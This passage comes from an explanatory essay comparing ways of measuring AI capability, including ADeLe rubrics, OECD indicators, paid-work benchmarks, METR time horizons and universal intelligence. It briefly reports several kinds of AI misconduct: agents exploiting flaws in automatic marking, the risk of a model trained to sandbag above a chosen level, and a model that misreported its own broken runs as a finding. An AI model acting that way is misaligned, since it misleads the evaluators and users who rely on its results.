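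GPT-4o's ratings sometimes differed widely from people's. For a question about the results of fertilisation, people gave 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, which the rubric separates from biology, while GPT-4o gave 4. Zhou and colleagues found no case where GPT-4o's rating was two or more levels below people's, which suggests that its larger errors tend to overstate demands. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the effect of individual errors, but consistently rating too high would shift the whole scale.

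The method does not depend on GPT-4o. Average agreement with the human ratings was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers reordered the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, agreement between GPT-4o's new and old ratings was 0.92.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the study, and it helped to grade the answers. If it gave high ratings to whatever it found difficult, its own results would fit the ratings too well. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o failed more often on questions where its rating differed from the human raters'. The correlation was close to zero on average, though it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales. This is somewhat reassuring, but ratings from a rater that shares no training data with the tested models would be better evidence.

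### From ratings to an ability score

Most questions make several demands at once, so a simple average over all questions at level 4 in natural sciences would also measure reading, logic and arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a question towards a scale only if it is rated no higher on any other scale. For example, one medical calculation is rated 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences and 3 for logic, so it counts only towards applied sciences.

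The remaining steps are mechanical:

1. Give the model all the questions and mark its answers.
2. Calculate its success rate at each level of a scale, using the questions that pass the filter.
3. Fit a success curve to these rates, with equal weight for each level unless it has fewer than 100 questions.
4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

In practice the researchers use the area under the curve, which is almost the same number when the curve starts near 100%. They also add an imaginary point to every curve, a 0% success rate at level 20, and weight it as much as all the real levels together.

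The paper gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. Of the 16,108 questions, 3,785 pass the filter for natural sciences, including 699 at level 5. The model answers 62% of the 3,785 correctly, and its curve crosses 50% at 4.3. If the testers put 500 copies of each level-5 question into the test, these hard questions would make up about 99% of it, and the model's average would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at level 5 and the weight of that level in the fit would not change.

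This example clearly shows performance changing while capability stays the same, but it is a favourable case because the added questions are copies. Level 5+ has no upper limit, so if the testers instead added new level 8 questions, the success rate at 5+ would fall and lower the ability score. The score therefore depends on which questions are at each level, though not on how many there are.

The filter also lets through questions on which two demands are equal. Suppose a model has all the scientific knowledge that level 4 requires but solves only half of the problems at level 4 in logic. If half of the level-4 science questions also demand level 4 in logic, the model will answer 75% of them correctly, and its score for science will be too low. Such overlaps are common. The scale for learning and abstraction, for instance, correlates strongly with the scales for logical reasoning and for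 monitoring one's own thinking.

The 15 models ranged from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to its o1, which answered 84%. Larger models had more knowledge, though the gain from the second-largest to the largest Llama model was small. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds.

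The result for modelling other minds is the least secure. Charts in Zhou and colleagues' supplement show that it rests on 343 questions for o1 but 1,237 for the DeepSeek reasoning models, so the scores may not be comparable. Some of the questions are also doubtful. Both the human raters and GPT-4o gave the top rating to a multiple-choice question about a celebrity deciding whether to deny a rumour, but a careful reader can answer it by logic alone, and GPT-4o answered it correctly.

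### What benchmarks demand

Demand levels also help testers check construct validity. A good test of logical reasoning should include questions at many levels of logic, to distinguish weak reasoners from strong ones. It should also keep other demands low, so that a failure shows a weakness in logic. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the 20 benchmarks lacked at least one of these qualities. For example, a set of Chinese civil-service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of levels that an improvement would barely change the scores. Few benchmarks demand much social understanding or spatial reasoning.

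The Zhou and colleagues supplement applies the rubrics to further benchmarks that researchers have cited as evidence that language models can or cannot reason:

| Benchmark | Typical level of reasoning | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, elementary word problems | 1 | Few |
| GSM8K, school word problems | Low | Few |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA, expert science questions | 3 | Scientific knowledge |
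| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, mixed problems | 3–4 | Volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH Hard, olympiad problems | 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025, olympiad proofs | 4–5 | Mathematical knowledge, volume |

These ratings explain how the same model can appear to reason well on one test and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored near the maximum on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the harder half. The first and last scores, taken alone, could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason, so Zhou and colleagues suggest asking how much it can reason. On their scales, many problems rise from level 3 to level 4 in the harder half of OlymMATH. This is close to where the model's success rate falls fastest as demand rises, so a moderate increase in demand produces a large drop in score.

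Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper in which reasoning models failed puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs require 7 moves and ten require 1,023, but the rule is the same. According to the ratings, making a puzzle larger mainly raises its volume, while its demand for reasoning stays at a middle level. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that the failures don't show an inability to reason.

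That conclusion depends on treating volume as separate from reasoning. One could reply that following a rule correctly for a thousand steps is part of reasoning well, especially if the model is supposed to plan or check proofs. The ratings cannot settle which definition of reasoning is right, but they are useful under either one because they show which demand rises with the size of the puzzle.

### Predicting success on single questions

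If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which ones a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and the guessing figure. The forest estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly without running the model on that question.

The predictions were measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it failed. If the predictor gave 0.9 and 0.6 to two successes, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two failures, it would put three of the four possible pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75. A perfect predictor would get 1, and one that gave every question the model's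 average score would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

For GPT-4o, AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from tasks that the predictor had trained on, 0.85 on tasks it had not trained on, and 0.83 on entirely new benchmarks. The study compares this approach with two others that use the text of the questions. One averages embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other trains a small Llama model to predict success. This table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

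| Basis of prediction | Known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Small Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings have little advantage on familiar tasks but a larger one on new tasks. They also give more accurate probabilities. On familiar tasks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for the small Llama model. Predictions were weaker for the strongest model, o1, with AUROC falling to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute such drops partly to a lack of questions hard enough to make strong models fail.

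Zhou and colleagues also tested which ratings make the predictions accurate. When GPT-4o gave each question a single difficulty rating, the average AUROC on known tasks was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the full result, so the 18 separate scales add a good deal. But atypicality, volume and the guessing figure, none of which rates an ability, reached 0.74 by themselves, and leaving them out lowered the full result only to 0.83. Long and unusual questions also tend to demand more ability, so the two kinds of rating contain much of the same information.

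These predictions support the demand ratings more than the ability scores, because the random forest doesn't use the ability scores. The supplement tests those scores with a formula that needs no training. For each scale, the formula puts the model's ability and the question's demand into the success curve, with a steepness of 1. A model with an ability of 4.3 would get 0.57 on a scale where the question demands level 4 and 0.33 where it demands level 5. The formula then combines the 18 results and the chance of guessing correctly into one estimate, using an average that gives extra weight to low values. Its best version had an average AUROC of 0.76 on the ADeLe questions. A capability profile is therefore informative by itself, but it predicts less well than a method that learns from thousands of the model's answers.

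### How independent the scales are

As Zhou and colleagues emphasise, their ability scores do not depend on which other models take the test. Adding a new model leaves every earlier score unchanged, unlike in scales that depend on the models compared. The scores still depend on models in other ways. GPT-4o assigns the levels, and a rater that gave consistently higher ratings would raise every model's ability score. The performance of GPT-4-class models also determined which benchmarks the researchers included.

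A more pressing problem for current models is the shortage of hard questions. After filtering, natural sciences has 699 questions at level 5, but modelling other minds has only 13. The scale has no upper limit, but the data stop at level 5. Several models succeeded on more than half of the questions even at that level, so their curves cross 50% somewhere above it. If a new model answered every question correctly, its curve would have to fall from 100% at level 5 to 0% at the imaginary level 20, and a curve that crossed 50% at level 7 would fit as well as one that crossed at 15.

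Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. This would extend the scale without changing the lower levels, but it would require harder questions and a rater who can judge them reliably. Even people with relevant training find it difficult to judge the demands of a research-level problem they cannot solve.

The newest models in the study, o1 and the DeepSeek reasoning models, date from December 2024 and January 2025. In May 2026, the project's page, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, still showed profiles for only the original 15 models. The scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, and o1's 84% suggests that the current questions would be too easy to distinguish well among much stronger models. The method could still work with new questions.

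ADeLe also covers only text, with no scales for vision, hearing or physical movement, and few of its questions involve acting in a changing environment. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an essay by one of the study's authors, describes adding propensities, such as a model's tendency to take risks, as a future step. These would need a different kind of scale, because a higher level is not always better. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rubrics also carries a risk. A developer could hide a model's abilities by training it to fail questions above a chosen level, which would produce a believable profile of a weaker model.

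### The OECD's expert ratings

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, takes a different approach in its AI Capability Indicators. Experts describe five levels of each ability and then decide which description matches the best current systems. The OECD spent five years on the project and released a trial version on 3 June 2025. According to the OECD (2025), 32 experts wrote the chapters of the companion technical report and another 25 reviewed them.

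Six of the OECD's nine indicators cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (with metacognition), and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, handling objects and the intelligence of robots, which ADeLe does not include. The technical report also includes a draft indicator for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the trial version.

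The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators* describes a scale from level 1, very limited or basic function, to level 5, full human capacity. The levels in between progress from narrow, specialised systems to more general ones. Each level has a short description of what systems at that level can do accurately and consistently, and the abilities hardest for AI are near the top.

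The experts base their ratings on formal tests, benchmark results and their own judgement, followed by peer review. The digital-policy project CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* gives three of the ratings:

| Ability | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Models such as GPT-4o understand meaning well and handle several kinds of input, but invent facts and learn little from use |
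| Manipulation | 2 | Robots adapt poorly to new situations |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Same reason |

The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024, so they describe systems of about the same age as those in the ADeLe study. It has since used the indicators to compare what AI can do with what jobs require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative work has the smallest total gap. The OECD presents this as a measure of exposure to AI, not a forecast of job losses. Adding the gaps together treats one step in language as equal to one step in manipulation, which the verbal descriptions don't guarantee.

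### Expert judgement and test results

Both methods rely on human judgement, but at different points. In ADeLe, experts write the rubrics, a machine uses them to rate each question, and the tested model's answers determine its level. In the OECD indicators, experts rate the AI systems directly. Someone who disagrees with an ADeLe score can examine the rating of each question, change it and recalculate, while someone who disputes an OECD rating has to argue about how well a description fits and how much weight to give conflicting evidence.

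Expert ratings are more useful where good tests are scarce. Even thousands of short questions could not measure how well a robot works in an unfamiliar kitchen, but specialists can compare demonstrations, published trials and known failures. They can also take account of a weakness that no benchmark measures. However, ratings take a long time to produce and are coarse. A system might improve a great deal at language but stay at level 3 because it still invents facts.

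A level also means something different under each method. The OECD describes what systems do consistently, while an ADeLe score marks the point of 50% success. Take Llama-3.1-405B's ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, and suppose that we wanted 90% success instead. On a logistic success curve with steepness a, the required level is

4.3 − ln(9) / a

or 2.1 if a is 1 and 3.2 if a is 2. The same model could then be above level 4 by one standard and barely above level 2 by the other. A policymaker who needs to know what a system can do dependably should ask for the level at 90% or 99% success, which testers can read off the same fitted curve.

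## Grading by real work and the time it takes people

An employer can't tell from even an accurate score for logical reasoning whether a system can do a particular job. Several proposals therefore test AI on work that people do for pay. The oldest counts whole jobs, and more recent ones use single tasks, complete projects or the hours a task would take a skilled person.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed the employment test in 2005 as an alternative to the Turing test. It measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. Nilsson wanted one system that could learn such jobs, since a thousand machines, each built for one job, could together get a perfect score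 without any of them being general.

The share of work a system can do depends on whether testers count occupations, workers or wages. Suppose a system can do only the two largest of an economy's ten occupations, which employ half of all workers but pay badly, so they account for only 30% of wages. The system's share is 20% by occupation, 50% by number of workers and 30% by wages.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the value of the work it can do, requiring a system to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in one respect, since the system has to do better than people and not just acceptably. But the charter does not explain how to measure value, and the value of a given kind of work changes over time. When machines make a kind of work cheaper, it makes up less of the economy, so a system that does that work could score lower under this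 definition without getting any worse.

Nilsson's list also includes physical work, which many later definitions leave out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks only whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI by this definition, but added that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

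### Single-task milestones

Other proposals use one task or a short list of tasks. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the idea to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. The article also describes Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, which a robot passes by enrolling at a university, taking classes as people do and earning a degree.

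In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five tasks: explaining what is happening in a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He offered to bet that no AI would manage three of them by 2029. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million by trading online.

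Passing a few tasks is weak evidence of generality. Suppose testers picked five tasks at random from everything people do. A system that could do only 55% of all tasks would still pass all five about one time in 20, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Passing published milestones is even weaker evidence, because developers know them in advance and can build a system to meet them.

A failure can mislead too. A robot might fail the coffee test only because its hand is clumsy, and Suleyman's test depends on luck and competition. If a thousand copies of the same system entered the same market, most would probably fail to make the money, even though all would be equally able.

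### Tests made from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on single pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Graders from the same occupation compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work at least as good. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

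The Remote Labor Index, released a month after GDPval, uses complete freelance projects and grades each result by whether a reasonable client would accept it. A reader's comment under Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) gives the early figures. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to the required standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or unusable files. These results are for 2025 models, so they do not show what current systems can do.

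The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. An earlier test, in February 2026, used tasks from the job of one researcher, Anson Ho, and the AI failed all of them. The October round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against a rubric of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

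Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart.

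In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

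Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for comparing strong models, but it also excludes some of the work that Fable 5.2 does well. The 82% is therefore not the share of Epoch's work that the model can do.

### Why these tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each test defines success. GDPval requires a model to match one expert's work on a well-specified task, the Remote Labor Index requires a whole project that a client would accept, and Epoch gives partial credit. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. Its average rubric score would be 65%, but it would meet all ten requirements in only 0.65^10, or about 1.3%, of projects. If it met each requirement 82% of the time,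 it would meet all ten in about 14% of projects. Real mistakes are not independent, but the example shows how the same model could score 65% on one test and a few per cent on another.

A partial score is also a poor guide to how much work remains. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

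The choice of tasks can even change which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks but came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that fields should not be chosen by their share of the economy, as they were for GDPval, because AI's effects are so uneven. GDPx instead covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out others such as government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to track the most expensive models, but because it deliberately excludes many jobs, it is a poor way to estimate the share of human jobs that AI could do.

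### How to calculate a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how difficult a task is by the time it takes people. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

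1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average.
2. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. A program marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the marking.
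4. METR fits a success curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted for each AI. This is the usual logistic curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. It uses the logarithm because going from one hour to two is a much larger change than going from 100 hours to 101. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β.

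At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is h = 2^(α/β). For any other success rate q, the horizon is

t_q = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

Suppose β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 10 hours. For 80% success, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The task therefore has to be shorter by a factor of 2^2.31, or about five, which puts the 80% horizon at about 2 hours.

| Chance of success | Longest task |
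|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one. Measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, a model that could do all the others would still fail 1% of the time. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

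A time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. Testers cannot make a long task by joining short ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

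The length of a task is only a rough guide to whether a particular AI can do it, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

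### Recent horizons and their uncertainty

Measured horizons have grown from minutes to many hours. Nguyen and Fithian give about four minutes for GPT-4. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives three reasons for this wide range: the test had few very long tasks, the human times for many of these were guessed rather than measured, and the model could already do most of the test. ADeLe has a similar problem with models that succeed on most of its hardest questions. When METR later added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, on 8 May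 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Revisions to the test have also changed the estimates. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. This raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which means 17-fold growth in a year instead of 10-fold. At the faster rate, it would take nearly eleven months to progress from the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 to the high end.

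In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices as AI models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating each task's human time as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because those who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. The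 analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

METR's newest results date from 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and reported that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some tasks in the new set would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

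### Time is not the same as difficulty

A task can take a long time because it is hard or because it is tedious. Copying out a telephone directory takes days, while an expert might need only ten minutes to see the key step of a proof, even if most people would never find it. ADeLe treats the time a task takes as only one of its 18 scales. METR's rule against joining separate tasks removes the most obvious cases of tedium, but a single coherent task can still contain a lot of routine work.

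Nguyen and Fithian tested how closely the time a task takes people matches its difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a curve that could bend to fit the data. Overall, longer tasks were harder for AI, but difficulty changed little between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

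The new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result supports using human time to measure difficulty over a wide range, but not treating every doubling as an equal gain in ability.

The measured time also depends on who does the task. METR's professionals start with little background knowledge, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows a program well might need only 20 minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer two hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon may therefore save that experienced colleague only 20 minutes. METR acknowledges that its times are probably longer than professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs.

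### Software tasks with clear answers

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do any kind of task that takes people eight hours. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For example, the horizon could be 10 hours in one field and a few minutes in another, so their average would not accurately describe either field.

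Tasks with clear scoring probably favour machines. METR's main tasks have precise instructions and a program that checks the answer, and developers can use the same kind of automatic check to train models by trial and error. Much ordinary work has no such check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole rather than only by an automatic test.

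The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to assess, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in Epoch's work, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

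*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of research tasks their models can handle inside the companies. Naam compares these estimates with METR-style horizons, which he extrapolates from an index of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's estimate for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's.

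These ratios are less certain than they look, because the longer horizons are Naam's extrapolations, not METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks inside the companies may be impossible. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, but 15% of requests cannot succeed at any length. To reach 80% overall, it needs a 94% success rate on the rest, since 0.94 × 0.85 is 0.8. Its 80% horizon then falls fivefold, from 2 hours to about 24 minutes, with no change in ability. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. The messiness of real work likely explains much of the rest.

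### Economic value and intelligence

METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It gives three reasons: the people in its comparison group lacked background knowledge, its tasks cover a narrow range, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Even so, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

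A more basic objection to every measure based on paid work is that pay depends on supply and demand as well as on how much intelligence a task requires. A combine harvester does work that once employed a large part of the population, but few people would call it intelligent. Caring for a relative at home takes judgement and social skill, but it is usually unpaid, so a measure based on wages would not count it.

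Nilsson's preference for one system that can learn many jobs excludes machines like the harvester, which can do only one. But the share of jobs still does not measure intelligence, because employers can also reorganise work around a machine's limits. Ernest Davis, who helped to devise the Winograd schemas, points out that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A dishwasher, for example, does most of the washing up although it cannot pick up a plate. Davis therefore thinks comparing AI with human abilities may be entirely irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be.

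## Scales that do not take human ability as the unit

Percentiles, shares of jobs and time horizons all measure systems against people. Their results depend on which people testers choose, and a percentile can't rise once a system beats everyone. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without referring to people. Their formula is exact, but nobody can calculate it, and its value depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. François Chollet later proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC-AGI tests put that idea into practice, although they still rely on people in several ways.

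### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later worked on the Levels of AGI, and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing each action from what it has seen so far. An environment μ is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action, such as a maze or a card game. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

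Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a complex one with K = 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9/8 = 0.1125 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5/8 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.0635 |

The simple environment counts 128 times as much as the complex one, so A is ahead of B even though A scores zero in the complex environment and has the lower plain average, 0.45 against 0.75.

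Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor. For example, if two diagnoses fit a patient's results equally well, a doctor may do better to choose a treatment that works tolerably for both than to bet on the simpler diagnosis.

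The definition grew out of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every program that could have produced its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and acts to get the most reward. Hutter proved that no other agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that many agents would still do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge of it. For example, a purpose-built driving system would drive a car better than AIXI but do worse in worlds that have nothing to do with driving. This doesn't refute the definition, which is about breadth, but it means that an agent with a high Υ won't necessarily be useful in the environment we live in.

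### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine or programming language it is written for. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translator program, so changing the machine changes K by no more than the length of a translator. That change hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long file, but it matters a great deal here because K is in the exponent.

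Suppose a different reference machine raises the simple environment's K from 3 to 11 and leaves the other at 10. Agent A now scores 0.9/2,048, or about 0.0004, and B scores 0.5/2,048 + 1/1,024, or about 0.0012. B is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any computable policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum on some reference machine. For each such policy, there is a world that gives full reward to an agent that follows it and nothing to one that departs from it. If that world has a very short program on the reference machine and all others have long ones, it gets nearly all the weight in the score. AIXI can do badly if its reference machine makes it expect permanent punishment for trying anything new, because it may never find out that the expectation is wrong. Leike and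 Hutter also showed that every policy has the property Hutter had proved for AIXI, that no other agent can do better in one computable environment without doing worse in another, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents.

The machines in these proofs are contrived. A test could sensibly use a small, natural machine instead, such as a very simple programming language. But "natural" has no agreed definition, so the result would still depend on a convention, much as a percentile depends on the group of people used for comparison.

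### From a formula to a test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which of them run forever. AIXI is even harder to compute. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure of successive guesses is sure to settle on AIXI's actions, though such a procedure exists for an agent whose expected reward is slightly below the best possible.

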